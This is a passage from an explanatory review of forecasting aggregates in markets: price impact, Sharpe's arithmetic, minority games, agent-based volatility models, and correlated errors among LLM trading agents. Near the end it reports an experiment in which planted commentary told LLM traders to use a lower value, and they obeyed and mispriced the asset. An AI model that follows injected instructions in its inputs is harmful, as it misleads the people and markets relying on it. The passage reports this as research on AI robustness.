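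Bouchaud, Gefen and colleagues explained the rest by letting the effect of each trade fade. After a buy order pushes the price up, new limit orders gradually bring it back. For returns to be unpredictable, the effect of a single trade has to decline as a power law with exponent

β = (1 − γ)/2

For France Télécom, γ was about 0.2, so β is about 0.4, and a trade's effect on the price shrinks to about 40% of its size each time the number of later trades grows tenfold. If the effect declined more slowly, the price would trend, and if it declined faster, the price would tend to reverse. Lillo and Farmer found evidence against this account, since limit orders and cancellations moved the price very little between one market order and the next, but they accepted that small effects might add up and that both mechanisms could be at work.

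The cancellation is not perfect, but the spread makes what remains hard to profit from. In France Télécom shares, the price moved an average of about 0.01 euros in the direction of a trade over the next 128 trades. That was half the typical spread, or about what a market order cost.

### The square-root law

Splitting an order reduces its price impact without eliminating it. Averaged over many metaorders, the impact of a metaorder follows a simple rule:

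impact ≈ Y × σ × √(Q/V)

Q is the number of shares in the metaorder, V is the day's trading volume, σ is the daily volatility, which the models described earlier can forecast, and Y is a constant not far from 1. If volatility is 2% and Y is 1, an order for 1% of the day's volume moves the price by

2% × √0.01 = 0.2%

and an order for 4% moves it by 0.4%. Buying four times as much only doubles the impact, because the first quarter of the larger order moves the price by 0.2% and the other three quarters together add another 0.2%.

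The price follows the same square-root curve while the order is under way, so the buyer pays on average two thirds of the final impact. The smaller order costs an extra 0.13% per share and the larger one 0.27%. Since the larger order also has four times as many shares, its total extra cost is eight times as high.

The speed at which an order is executed has little effect on its price impact. Bouchaud, Mastromatteo and Tóth (2026), in *On Bonart's interpretation of the Square-Root Impact Law*, describe two orders of the same size, one making up 0.1% of trading while it is active and the other 1%. The first takes ten times as long to execute, but both have essentially the same impact.

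Physicists and economists have long disputed whether the exponent is exactly one half in every market or only close to it in most. Earlier studies mostly used the private records of single funds. In *Does the square-root price impact law belong to the strict universal scalings?*, Sato and Kanazawa (2024) used data covering all accounts and all heavily traded shares on the Tokyo exchange from 2012 to 2019. They treated each unbroken run of buys or sells by one trader as a metaorder and estimated the exponent separately for each share and each active trader.

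| | Number of estimates | Average exponent | Standard deviation | Standard deviation in simulations with an exponent of exactly 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By share | 2,299 | 0.489 | 0.071 | 0.062 |
| By trader | 1,293 | 0.493 | 0.177 | 0.167 |

Shares that traded both before and after the exchange upgraded its system in 2015 count twice. The estimates differ by little more than sampling error would produce. The simulations by share also averaged 0.489, so the small shortfall from 0.5 probably comes from the method. The evidence is strong, but it covers only one exchange.

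The American evidence is less direct, because the data are anonymous and Vasaikar (2026) had to guess which orders were parts of the same larger order. In *Empirical Confirmation of the Square-Root Law of Market Impact*, Vasaikar found that a square root fitted the relation between order size and price impact in Apple shares better than a straight line or a logarithm over 178 trading days.

The constant Y is less settled than the exponent. Bouchaud, Mastromatteo and Tóth give a usual value of about 0.5, the Tokyo average was 0.84, and Vasaikar's estimate for Apple fell from 0.69 to 0.34 after a correction for bias. A trader who set Y to 1 could overestimate the cost by a factor of two or more.

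The law also describes only the average impact. If an institution spreads a buy order for 1% of the day's volume over the whole day, the 0.2% impact is added to a typical daily move of 2%. If those moves are normally distributed, the chance that the price ends the day higher is about 54%. Even with 10,000 such orders, the average impact would have a standard error of about a tenth of its value, which helps explain why the Tokyo study used only shares with more than 100,000 metaorders.

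### Rival explanations of the square root

One theory starts from traders who would buy or sell at some price but have not yet placed an order. Few of them are left close to the current price, because those who were willing to trade there already have. If their number rises in proportion to the distance from the current price, moving the price by a distance d requires a volume proportional to d², so the impact of a volume Q is proportional to √Q. But when the metaorder is a small part of trading, as it usually is, the theory predicts that trading ten times more slowly reduces the impact by a factor of about 3.2, which researchers don't observe.

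Two other theories derive the impact exponent from the distribution of metaorders. In one, it equals α − 1, with the same α that governs the memory of order flow. In the other, it equals the corresponding exponent for metaorder volume minus 1. Both α and the volume exponent are typically about 1.5, so both theories predict an impact exponent of about 0.5, which is right on average. But the theories also imply that the impact exponent should vary from share to share, and Sato and Kanazawa found no correlation between the predicted and measured values, so a share's α predicts how persistent its order flow is but not its impact exponent.

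Bonart's *Diffusive in plain sight* (2026) derives the square-root law from the unpredictability of prices. If returns are unpredictable both with and without a given investor's trades, the investor's impact must build up like a random walk. A random walk's typical distance grows with the square root of the number of steps, which here are the child orders. Bouchaud, Mastromatteo and Tóth object that the law describes average impact, whereas a random walk can have a large typical distance and an average displacement of zero. For the typical distance to become an average impact, the market would have to detect when each metaorder began, which is very hard with anonymous orders. On one reading of Bonart's argument, a metaorder that comes long after the investor's previous one should not follow the law. The three critics say that this conflicts with data from Capital Fund Management, where they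 work, though they are still re-examining the data.

They prefer an argument based on how much metaorders together contribute to the day's volatility. Suppose 100 independent metaorders each make up 1% of the volume, and Y is 0.5. Each moves the price by 0.05σ, and because their directions are random, together they produce a standard deviation of √100 × 0.05σ = 0.5σ, which is a quarter of the day's variance. If 400 metaorders each make up 0.25% of the volume, each moves the price by 0.025σ, and the total is still 0.5σ. Under a linear law with the same impact at 1% of volume, the 400 metaorders would produce only 0.25σ, or about 6% of the variance. Only the square-root law keeps this share of the variance constant however many metaorders there are. The three researchers acknowledge that the argument doesn't explain why the share should be constant.

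*Order Splitting and Liquidity Replenishment Are Jointly Necessary for the Square-Root Law* (2026) removes possible causes of the law one at a time. The law largely broke down only when traders could not split their orders or when new limit orders could not replace those already used. Forecasters can use the law even though its mechanism is still disputed.

### Trading volume

Volume is also forecastable. It tends to be highest near the opening and the close, and busy periods tend to follow busy periods. When Lillo and Farmer divided their data into 324 samples, the value of successive trades had long memory in 94% of them.

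The daily pattern survives because traders who act on the forecast strengthen the pattern. By the square-root law, an order has less impact when volume is high relative to volatility, so institutions that can choose when to trade prefer to trade when others do. Admati and Pfleiderer modeled this kind of bunching in a well-known 1988 paper.

Volume and volatility rise together. A single trade typically moves the price by an amount comparable to the spread s, and the moves are nearly uncorrelated, so over a day with N trades

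daily variance ≈ constant × N × s²

France Télécom's price typically moved by about 0.01 euros per trade, and the share had around 10,000 trades a day. This implies a daily volatility of √10,000 × 0.01 = 1 euro. On a day with 40,000 trades and the same spread, volatility would be 2 euros. The formula does not show whether trading causes volatility or the reverse, since news can bring in traders and move the price at the same time.

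### Sharpe's arithmetic

Competition makes the average result of active managers easy to forecast. Active managers choose shares that they expect to do well, while passive investors hold every share in proportion to its market value, usually through an index fund. William Sharpe's *The Arithmetic of Active Management* (1991) shows that several common claims for active management, such as that it works better for small companies, cannot be true of active investors as a whole.

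Suppose passive investors own 30% of a market that returns 8% in a year. They hold the same mix as the market, so they earn 8% before costs. Active investors own everything else, and their average return A has to satisfy

0.3 × 8% + 0.7 × A = 8%

The only solution is A = 8%. An active manager who earns 12% must have bought shares that other active investors sold or held too little of, and those investors earn less than 8%. Active managers also pay for research and trade more often, so Sharpe concludes that their average return after costs must be lower than passive investors'.

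Elm Wealth (2023), an investment firm, estimates that active funds for US shares charge on average about 0.6% a year more than index funds. In the example, the active investor earns 7.3% a year after costs of 0.7%, and the index investor earns 7.9% after costs of 0.1%. After 20 years at those rates, 100 grows to 409 in the active fund and 458 in the index fund. Elm Wealth adds that many active portfolios are concentrated in a few shares, and that the extra risk can cost their owners as much as the fees do.

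Sharpe's result applies to the average dollar and does not determine how many funds trail an index. In recent comparisons by S&P Dow Jones Indices, which earns money from index funds, roughly nine in ten active US funds that invest in large companies trailed the S&P 500 over 15 years. Sharpe's arithmetic alone does not imply such a high figure. If each fund trailed by an average of 0.6% a year, with an independent yearly standard deviation of 5%, about 55% of funds would trail over one year and 68% over 15. The reported figure is higher partly because the comparison counts closed funds as failures and because funds have costs besides their fees. Mutual funds may also lose to other active investors, such as hedge funds, which is consistent with Sharpe's result.

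Picking the winning funds in advance is much harder than forecasting the average fund's result. In *On Persistence in Mutual Fund Performance* (1997), Carhart found that funds' costs and the recent momentum of the shares they held explained most of the persistence in their returns. The main persistence left unexplained was among the worst funds, which tended to keep performing badly. An investor can therefore avoid some likely losers, mostly by avoiding high costs, but a fund's past success is little help in identifying a skilled manager.

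Lasse Pedersen's *Sharpening the Arithmetic of Active Management* (2018) challenges Sharpe's proof. Sharpe assumed that passive investors hold the market without ever trading, but companies list new shares and buy back old ones, so index funds have to trade to keep matching the market. Active investors as a group can gain from those trades.

Suppose the market is worth 1,000, index funds own 300 of it, and a company worth 10 lists its shares. Active investors buy all the shares at a fair price, then sell 30% of them to the index funds for 10% more than they are worth. The index funds pay 3.3 for shares worth 3, so they lose 0.1% of their holdings, and active investors gain about 0.04% of theirs. Pedersen is right that active and index investors' returns are only approximately equal before costs. But active investors would need gains several times larger than this every year to reverse Sharpe's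 conclusion, since the fee gap is 0.6%.

### Accounting and behaviour

Sharpe's result follows from how the two groups are defined, so establishing it requires no data. It would hold even if active managers chose their shares by tossing coins, or if they all became twice as skilled, since their opponents would have improved just as much. If a survey finds that active investors as a whole beat the market before costs, it probably left out some of them or gave small funds the same weight as large ones, or the passive investors were trading.

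The long memory of order flow depends on traders' behaviour. If institutions stopped splitting orders and arranged each large purchase privately in a single trade, most of the memory would probably disappear, though the number of shares bought would still equal the number sold. A forecaster who relies on a behavioural regularity therefore has to keep checking that it holds. The square-root law passed one such check in Tokyo, where estimates of its exponent stayed close to one half even though the exchange upgraded its trading system in the middle of the sample.

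Forecasts based on accounting are more certain than those based on observed regularities, but they cover less. An investor who knows the costs can use Sharpe's arithmetic to predict the average gap between active and passive returns, but not next year's market return, the level of fees or how widely funds' results will differ. The square-root law is an observed regularity that could fail at any time, but until it does, it gives a trader a useful estimate of what an order will cost.

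The two kinds of regularity are easy to confuse in a simulated market, where a total may be the same in every run only because the program's rules fix it. Itkin's test, described in a later section, checks for this.

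## Models in which competition produces predictable aggregates

In a simulated market, unlike a real one, a researcher knows the rule that every trader follows and can change one rule at a time. Two of the simplest models have no prices. In both, each agent tries to do what most others are not doing.

### The El Farol problem

Arthur (1994), in *Inductive Reasoning and Bounded Rationality*, imagined 100 people who decide every week whether to go to El Farol, a bar in Santa Fe. The evening is enjoyable if fewer than 60 of them come. They can't consult each other, and they know only how many people came in past weeks. Any forecast they all share turns out wrong, because if everyone expects fewer than 60 people, everyone goes.

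Arthur gave each simulated agent a random handful of forecasting rules, such as "the same as last week" or "the average of the last four weeks". Each week, agents used whichever of their rules had been most accurate so far and attended if it forecast fewer than 60. Attendance swung widely from week to week, but its average always settled at 60. If 70% of the rules in use forecast more than 60, only 30 agents attended, so rules that forecast low numbers looked more accurate and more agents adopted them. In the long run, about 40% of the rules in use forecast above 60 and 60% below, although the rules in each group kept changing.

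The simulation has no randomness once the agents have their rules, so someone who knew all the rules could calculate every decision. Forecasting average attendance requires knowing only the bar's capacity.

How far attendance strays from 60 depends on how many rules each agent has. Johnson, Jarvis and colleagues (1998), in *Volatility and Agent Adaptability in a Self-Organizing Market*, drew the rules from a pool of 45 and found the smallest fluctuations when each agent had about four. This minimum persisted when they varied the mix of rules. An agent with a single rule has to keep using it, however bad it is. Agents who each have most of the pool share nearly all their rules and tend to make the same choice, so attendance is usually well above or well below 60. The researchers concluded that more adaptable traders typically make a market more volatile, though they modelled attendance at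 a bar and applied the result to markets by analogy.

### The minority game

Challet and Zhang (1997), in *Emergence of Cooperation and Organization in an Evolutionary Game*, reduced Arthur's problem to two symmetrical choices. In each round, an odd number N of agents choose +1 or −1, and those on the less crowded side win. The choices can stand for buying and selling, since sellers get a better price when most traders want to buy. All agents see the same history, the winning sides of the last M rounds.

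A strategy is a table with a choice for every possible history. If M is 3, there are 2³ = 8 histories and 2⁸ = 256 different strategies. Each agent receives a few strategies at random, usually two, and keeps them for the whole game. After each round it updates the score U of every strategy it holds, including the ones it did not use:

U(t+1) = U(t) − sign(a × A)

Here, a is the choice the strategy recommended and A is the sum of all the agents' choices. If 54 of 101 agents choose +1 and 47 choose −1, A is 7 and the −1 side wins. Strategies that recommended −1 gain a point and the others lose one. In the next round each agent follows its highest-scoring strategy.

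The average of A is zero by symmetry, so researchers look at its variance per agent, σ²/N. They also measure the remaining predictability of the winning side:

H = average over all histories of (mean of A after that history)²

If H is zero, the last M results are no help in forecasting which side will win next. Both quantities, with H also measured per agent, depend on the control parameter

α = 2^M/N

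which is the number of possible histories divided by the number of agents. Yeung and Zhang (2008), in *Minority Games*, credit this discovery to a 1999 paper by Savit, Manuca and Riolo. It means that 101 agents who remember six rounds have about the same variance per agent as 1,600 agents who remember ten, so a small simulation can forecast a large one.

The natural baseline is a population of agents who choose by tossing coins. Each toss adds 1 to the variance of A, so 101 agents give a variance of 101 and a standard deviation of about 10. In about 95% of rounds, the larger side has at most 60 agents.

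### Where competition removes predictability

With two strategies per agent, H is zero below α ≈ 0.34 and positive above it. With 101 agents, α crosses this value when memory increases from five rounds (α = 0.32) to six (α = 0.63).

A counting argument explains the threshold. For the winning side to be unpredictable, the two sides must balance on average after each of the 2^M possible histories, and each history is a separate condition. Only agents who keep switching strategies can help meet these conditions, because the rest always use the same one. At the threshold about a third of the agents are switchers, or about 34 out of 101, which is enough to balance 32 histories but not 64. Agents create this balance unintentionally. As they move to strategies that have been winning, they gradually remove whatever made those strategies win.

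Above the threshold, the variance is the sum of a predictable part and the noise from switching:

σ²/N = H/N + (1 − Q)/2

Q is 1 if each agent always uses the same one of its two strategies, and 0 if every agent uses both equally often. In 2000, Challet, Marsili and Zecchina found how to calculate both terms by treating the game like a disordered magnet and finding the state with the lowest H. Their solution is exact for very large populations, and the values in the table come from applying it to 101 agents.

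| Rounds remembered | α | Variance per agent | Standard deviation of A | Share of variance that the history predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.63 | 0.22 | 4.7 | 29% |
| 7 | 1.27 | 0.42 | 6.5 | 47% |
| 8 | 2.53 | 0.62 | 7.9 | 51% |
| 10 | 10.1 | 0.90 | 9.5 | 50% |
| Coin tosses | – | 1.00 | 10.0 | 0% |

With a memory of six rounds, the fluctuations are less than half as large as they would be if the agents tossed coins, although no agent is trying to cooperate. With a memory of ten, they are almost as large as with coins, but an outsider who had learned the average of A after each of the 1,024 histories could still forecast half of the variance. The agents can't exploit this because each has only two fixed strategies, and after half of the histories both lead to the same choice.

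Below the threshold, the agents form crowds. With a memory of two rounds, only eight strategies differ substantially from each other. The 101 agents hold 202 strategies in total, or about 25 copies of each of the eight. If 30 agents use the most successful strategy and 5 use its exact opposite, one side gets 25 more of these agents than the other in every round. This adds 25² = 625 to the variance, while 35 agents tossing coins would add only 35.

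In this crowded phase the standard deviation generally grows in proportion to N, whereas with coin tosses it grows with √N. Its exact size also depends on the agents' starting scores and on how sharply they react to differences in score, so a forecaster needs to know these as well as α. If the agents begin with a strong preference for one of their strategies, the fluctuations can be much smaller than with coin tosses.

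Outcomes in this so-called unpredictable phase still follow a pattern. When a side wins after a particular history, the strategies that recommended it gain points, so more agents choose that side when the same history returns, and it loses. The results alternate and average out, which is why H is zero. Challet and Galla found that the correlation between the values of A on successive appearances of the same history approaches −1 as α falls towards zero. A newcomer who remembered which side won the last time a history appeared could therefore forecast the winner, at least until others copied the method. Competition in this model removes the patterns that the agents' strategies can detect, but may leave others.

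Cavagna replaced the real history with random strings that all the agents saw, and the variance hardly changed. The agents need to react to the same information, but it need not be the real history. Giving them more strategies usually made them do worse, as in Johnson and colleagues' bar. Challet and Zhang also periodically replaced the worst player with a copy of the best. Fluctuations fell if one of the copied strategies could change at random. When the copies were exact, the population filled with clones and the fluctuations became enormous.

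### Laboratory tests with people

Groups of people in laboratories also produce predictable aggregates. In market-entry games, players choose whether to enter a market that pays less as more of them enter. Daniel Kahneman, who ran an early version, wrote in 1988 that to a psychologist the result "looks like magic", because the number of entrants came so close to the market's capacity without the players communicating. Sundali, Rapoport and Seale repeated the game in 1995 with groups of 20 and capacities from 1 to 19. Entry again followed capacity closely, but individuals differed widely and did not follow the random pattern that game theory prescribes.

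Selten and colleagues published a similar test in 2007, in which groups of 18 people repeatedly chose between a main road and a side road. In equilibrium 12 would take the main road and 6 the side road. The averages were very close to these numbers, but people were still changing roads when the sessions ended. Bottazzi and Devetag had groups of five play the minority game itself. If all five choose at random, an average of 1.56 people win each round, out of a possible 2, and the groups generally did somewhat better than that. (Large language models have since played crowding games too, as a later section describes.)

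These games have negative feedback, since an action becomes less attractive as more people take it. Heemeijer, Hommes and colleagues compared negative and positive feedback in a 2009 experiment in which six people forecast a price and their average forecast then determined it. The equilibrium price was 60 under both kinds of feedback. An average forecast of 70 produced a price of about 50.5 with negative feedback and about 69.5 with positive feedback. Prices soon settled near 60 with negative feedback, but with positive feedback they often drifted or swung around it for a long time. An observer could therefore forecast the average well by predicting 60 under negative feedback, but could not rely on that method under positive feedback.

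### Speculators who can stay out

In the basic minority game, everyone must play every round, and the game has neither the heavy tails nor the volatility clustering of real returns. Challet, Marsili and Zhang (2001), in *Stylized facts of financial markets and market crashes in Minority Games*, reproduced both features by adding a price, whose return in each round is proportional to A, and splitting the traders into two groups. Producers trade for business reasons and always react the same way to a given piece of news, so they leave patterns in the price. Speculators look for those patterns and stay out of the market unless a strategy earns more than a small fixed reward for waiting.

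The news arrives at random, and with producers alone the price follows a random walk without clustering or heavy tails. As speculators join, H falls, and beyond a critical number of speculators it reaches zero. Many of them then stay out of the market and wait for better opportunities. When there are far more speculators than opportunities, the market goes through a cycle. After a crash, nearly all the speculators stay out and the producers' patterns reappear. Speculators gradually return to exploit these patterns, until a large number rush in at once and cause the next violent price move. Crashes become more frequent with more speculators and less frequent with a higher reward for waiting.

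These results depend on speculators ignoring their own effect on A when they score the strategies they are not using. Suppose everyone else's orders cancel out and one speculator buys a unit, so A is +1. The payoff is −a × A, so buying loses 1. The speculator's other strategy was to sell, and its score rises by 1, as if selling would have gained 1. But selling would have made A −1 and also lost 1. Speculators therefore overrate the strategies they are not using. The error is small, but it can make them switch because competition has already pushed average gains close to zero.

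When speculators allow even roughly for their own price impact, each soon settles on one strategy or stops trading. Individual speculators become predictable, and the heavy tails and volatility clustering disappear. Large institutions in real markets do estimate their impact, for example with the square-root law, so ignoring price impact is unlikely to fully explain volatility clustering.

### How removing patterns can cause bursts

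Patzelt and Pawelzik argued in *An inherent instability of efficient markets* (2013) that removing predictable patterns can itself destabilise a market, an idea they had set out in *Unstable Price Dynamics as a Result of Information Absorption in Speculative Markets* (2012). In their model, strategies gain influence on the price when they make money, so the market as a whole comes to eliminate predictable price changes. This can work well if traders react mostly to outside information. If they react mostly to patterns in past prices, the market first moves towards efficiency and then becomes unstable.

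Once traders have removed most of the patterns from prices, their recent gains and losses are largely luck, so influence shifts between strategies mostly by chance. Someone balancing a stick on a fingertip has a similar problem, because the stick's small movements while it is almost upright are mostly noise and a poor guide to how it will respond to a large push. In the market, a burst of large moves follows when the price moves in a way that the favoured strategies handle badly. The burst gives traders new patterns to learn from, and the market calms down again. Price direction stays hard to forecast for most of this cycle, but the bursts give returns heavy tails and clustered volatility.

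### Market rules and traders' behaviour

Some aggregates hardly depend on how the traders think. In 1993 Gode and Sunder replaced the people in a laboratory market with "zero-intelligence" programs that made random bids and offers. When the market's rules stopped them from trading at a loss, the programs captured close to 100% of the possible gains from trade, about as much as human traders did. Without that restriction, they captured less.

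Suppose a small market has two buyers who value a good at 10 and 8, and two sellers who can produce it for 3 and 5. Two trades create a total gain of (10 + 8) − (3 + 5) = 10, whoever trades with whom and at whatever price. Gains are lost only if a trader with a worse offer takes someone's place. A seller with costs of 9, for instance, must ask for at least 9 and is therefore likely to be undercut. The total gain can be forecast from the traders' values and costs, but how it is divided depends on the random prices. Dave Cliff and Janet Bruten showed in 1997 that the average price in such markets can also settle some way from its competitive level when supply and demand are not symmetrical. The rules therefore explain the market's efficiency much better than they explain its prices.

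In the model that Lux and Marchesi published in 1999, some traders compare the price with the asset's fundamental value, the price justified by its expected future payouts. Others follow trends and the mood of the crowd. Traders switch to whichever approach has recently been more profitable. When trend-followers become too numerous, the price becomes volatile, and the resulting gaps between price and value make trading on fundamental value profitable again. Changes in the fundamental value are independent and follow the bell curve, so the heavy tails and clustered volatility of the model's returns come mainly from the traders' behaviour.

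### Does the clustering come from news?

A simpler explanation is that price moves cluster because news does. A war or a banking crisis brings weeks of important announcements, and prices might just follow them. *How to grow a bubble* (Harras and Sornette, 2008) cites a 1989 study by Cutler and colleagues, which found that news explains no more than a third of the variance of returns. Other causes could therefore explain much of the variance, but the finding doesn't rule out news, because researchers can only count the news they identify.

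Models show that volatility can cluster even when news does not. In Ghoulmie's *Heterogeneity and feedback in an agent-based market model* (2004), all traders receive the same piece of news each day, independent of earlier news, and trade only if it exceeds a personal threshold. Each trader occasionally resets the threshold to the size of the latest price move, so large moves tend to raise thresholds and small ones tend to lower them. If 1% of traders do so each day, a threshold lasts 100 days on average, so the market's sensitivity to news changes slowly and volatility clusters. The traders don't copy each other and aren't divided into trend-followers and others.

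In Harras and Sornette's model, traders do copy each other. They combine public news, private information and the expected decisions of their neighbours, and give more weight to news and to neighbours that have recently predicted the price well. The news is again random, but after a lucky run of good news many traders come to trust the same sources and buy. Their buying pushes the price up, which seems to confirm that those sources were right. The bubble ends in a crash that takes the price below its fundamental value.

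### Why matching the facts is weak evidence

The models explain volatile periods in quite different ways.

| Model | What produces the volatile periods |
|---|---|
| Challet and colleagues | Speculators who were staying out return together |
| Patzelt and Pawelzik | Successful strategies remove the patterns they learn from |
| Lux and Marchesi | Traders switch to trend-following and back |
| Ghoulmie | Traders adjust how much news it takes to make them trade |
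| Harras and Sornette | Traders copy neighbours and trust sources that were recently right |

The main objection to all five models is that each produces bursts much like those in real data, but they can't all be the main cause. If clustering is nearly certain under all five, observing it in a real market does not change their relative odds. It is still evidence against models that cannot produce clustering, such as those with independent returns drawn from a single bell curve.

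Adjustable parameters weaken the evidence further. Challet and colleagues chose theirs to bring the tail exponent close to that of real markets, and noted that this exponent changes with the number of speculators. In their simulations, the exponent for how quickly volatility's correlation with its past values decays ranged from 0.09 to 0.6, compared with a typical value of about 0.3 in real markets. Lussange and colleagues report that most researchers calibrate such models by hand until the results look realistic. Sornette (2014), in *Physics and Financial Economics*, lists robustness and calibration as open problems for the field.

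Researchers can strengthen the evidence for a model by testing a part of it that the familiar facts do not already determine. The order-splitting theory in the previous section passed such a test with the Tokyo account data. For a comparable test of volatility clustering, researchers would have to track how individual traders change their strategies, thresholds or sources of information before a burst of volatility begins.

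Volatility forecasters need to know which model is right only if traders' behavior changes. In Challet and colleagues' model, volatility clustering disappears once speculators allow for their own price impact. Ghoulmie's traders keep no record of what their strategies would have earned, so the same correction would leave the clustering unchanged.

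## When averaging over many agents fails

In the first section, the number of buyers among 10,000 traders was easy to forecast when they decided independently, but not when they all followed the same coin toss. Real populations usually fall between these two cases, and even a slight tendency to err together limits how well anyone can forecast their average.

### The variance floor

An agent's error here is the difference between what it does and what the forecaster expected. Suppose that each of N agents has an error with variance σ², and that the errors of any two agents have a correlation of ρ. The variance of the sum contains σ² once for each agent and ρσ² once for each of the N(N − 1) ordered pairs. Dividing by N² gives the variance of the average:

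Var(average) = σ²/N + (N − 1)ρσ²/N = (1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

The first term shrinks towards zero as the population grows. The second term, ρσ², is the variance floor and stays the same however many agents there are. If errors are independent, ρ is zero and there is no floor.

Even a small correlation between traders' choices greatly increases the forecasting error in a large population. For the 10,000 independent traders, the typical error in forecasting the number of buyers was about 50. If the correlation between their choices is only 0.01, the error rises to about 500, or 5% of the traders. It would still be about 5% with a million traders. Insurers have the same problem when many policies pay out together, as a later section describes.

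Researchers often express this as the number of independent agents whose average would be equally precise:

N_eff = N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ)

As the number of agents N grows, the effective number of independent agents approaches but never exceeds 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation between agents. This limit is 100 when the correlation is 0.01 and two when it is 0.5.

### A floor for language models that trade

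Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, estimated the floor for LLM agents, in this case large language models that buy and sell. They gave seven models 64 trading scenarios that varied the gap between an asset's price and its fundamental value, recent price trends, volatility and analysts' views. For each model, they averaged five answers per scenario and used a regression to remove the part of its trades explained by the price gap. For example, if the value is 120 and the price is 100, some buying is a response to the gap of 20. They then measured how closely the remaining parts of the trades moved together across models.

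The remainder had a variance of 0.021 for a single model and a floor of 0.010, which implies a correlation of about 0.48. The formula then gives these variances for the average:

| Number of agents | Correlation of 0.48 | Independent errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.021 | 0.021 |
| 10 | 0.0111 | 0.0021 |
| 1,000 | 0.0100 | 0.00002 |

Going from one agent to ten removes nearly half the variance, but adding another 990 removes little more. With 1,000 correlated agents, the standard deviation is only 31% lower than with one agent, compared with 97% lower if the agents were independent. The figures for ten and 1,000 agents are extrapolations, because Ross and colleagues checked the formula on groups of two to eight drawn from their seven models. They list population size as something still to test.

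More capable models had more strongly correlated remainders. A pair's average score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, explained 58% of the variation in correlation between pairs (p < 0.001), and a ranking based on people's preferences between chatbots explained 47.5% (p = 0.001). These p-values are probably too low, because each of the seven models appears in six of the 21 pairs. The models are mostly their makers' smaller ones. The paper's appendix lists eight, including GPT-5-nano, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

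The researchers also found that two models from the same company were not significantly more correlated than two from different companies, and concluded that using more providers would not address the main cause. This is weak evidence because the eight listed models include two from each of four companies, so any seven of them contain only three same-company pairs.

The floor can fall even when correlation rises, because better models may also make smaller errors. If ρ rises from 0.4 to 0.6 while σ² halves, the floor falls by a quarter.

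### When the shared signal is wrong

Agreement between agents can improve prices if what they agree on is true. In a second experiment, Ross and colleagues simulated a market for one asset whose fundamental value jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. They mixed LLM traders with traders who bought and sold at random, and tested three models, one at a time, as the LLM traders. All the LLM traders saw a slightly noisy estimate of the value. With all three models, the price stayed closer to the value as the LLM traders' share of the market grew.

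When only LLM traders were left, the average gap between price and value was 1.33 with Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, 1.69 with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 2.10 with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet is the most capable of the three, but it traded least aggressively on the gap. These averages come from five runs per condition.

In a third experiment, every trader received eight comments in each round, all claiming that the displayed value was 25–30% too high. Suppose the value has just risen to 120 and the price is still 100. A trader who believes the comments values the asset at about 95 and sells when it should buy. With only LLM traders in the market, the average pricing error was five to seven times as large as with random traders alone. Sonnet's orders moved the price towards the true value only 42% of the time, whereas every order by all three models did so when the commentary was harmless and mixed.

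The comments also included an instruction to use the lower estimate, so the experiment partly measured the traders' obedience. It had only three runs per condition, and because each market contained a single model, it did not test whether a mixture of models would have resisted better.

### Why correlation cuts both ways

A forecaster would have predicted these prices badly from the asset's true value alone, but could have used the commentary to predict that they would be too low. Whether correlation helps or hurts a forecast therefore depends on whether the forecaster can see what the agents are responding to.

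Write each agent's action as

action = s + u + e

where s is a shared response to something the forecaster can see, u is a shared response to something the forecaster cannot see, and e is the agent's own independent error. Both s and u raise the correlation between agents. But a forecaster who has learned how agents respond to the visible signal can predict s, which leaves an error with variance

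Var(u) + Var(e)/N

The table uses the variances from Ross and colleagues' first experiment, which are 0.010 for the shared part and 0.011 for the rest. The correlation between agents is 0.48 in every row.

| How much of the shared variance is visible | R² for one agent | R² for the average of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| Half | 24% | 50% |
| All | 48% | 99.9% |

In the last row, the forecaster misses more than half the variation in any single agent's behaviour and predicts the average almost perfectly.

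The measured floor of 0.010 probably includes some visible variance. The regression removed only the response to the price gap, but the scenarios also differed in trends, volatility and analysts' views. If all seven models buy after an analyst's favourable comment, that counts as correlated error, even though anyone who read the prompt could learn to expect it. The figure is therefore a floor for a forecaster who knows only the price gap.

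Li and Bandyopadhyay (2026), in *Shared Models, Selective Trading, and Order Flow*, found a shared response of this kind in simulated markets with five agents from each of three model families. They changed only the wording of a company announcement. Adding one favourable and one unfavourable opinion to the same facts reduced net buying for all six announcements, both in the main test and in a repeat with different wording. In the main test, net buying fell from about six shares per market to roughly none. The effect on which family gained a larger share of the trading was less consistent, with the same pattern under both wordings for only three announcements. A forecaster who saw the text could have predicted the fall in total buying more reliably than which family would gain share.

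### Other measurements of correlated errors

Language models tend to make the same mistakes on many other tasks. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared over 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice questions. On one public leaderboard, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they chose among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models agreed on more of their mistakes, as in the trading experiment. Models from the same company also shared more errors on both leaderboards studied, whereas Ross and colleagues had too few pairs to detect such an effect.

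Three other studies report correlations that can be used in the formula. The last column of the table gives 1/ρ, the largest number of independent agents that a population of any size could be equivalent to if the correlation between different models is ρ.

| Study | Task | Same model | Different models | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ross and colleagues | Trading scenarios | – | 0.48 | 2.1 |
| Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* | Choosing the true one of two answers | 0.68 | 0.40 | 2.5 |
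| Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* | Rough numerical estimates | 0.91 | 0.59 | 1.7 |
| Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint* | Probabilities of future events | – | 0.77 | 1.3 |

Begin and colleagues let copies of one small model bet against each other on the answers to questions about popular misconceptions. Accuracy was between 66% and 70% with 5 to 40 agents, about the same as with one agent alone. They traced much of the correlation between agents to preference optimisation, a training step that teaches a model to favour answers people prefer. In one family of models, this step raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.80 in the smaller version and from 0.47 to 0.75 in the larger. Shared errors may be more common than usual on questions about popular misconceptions.

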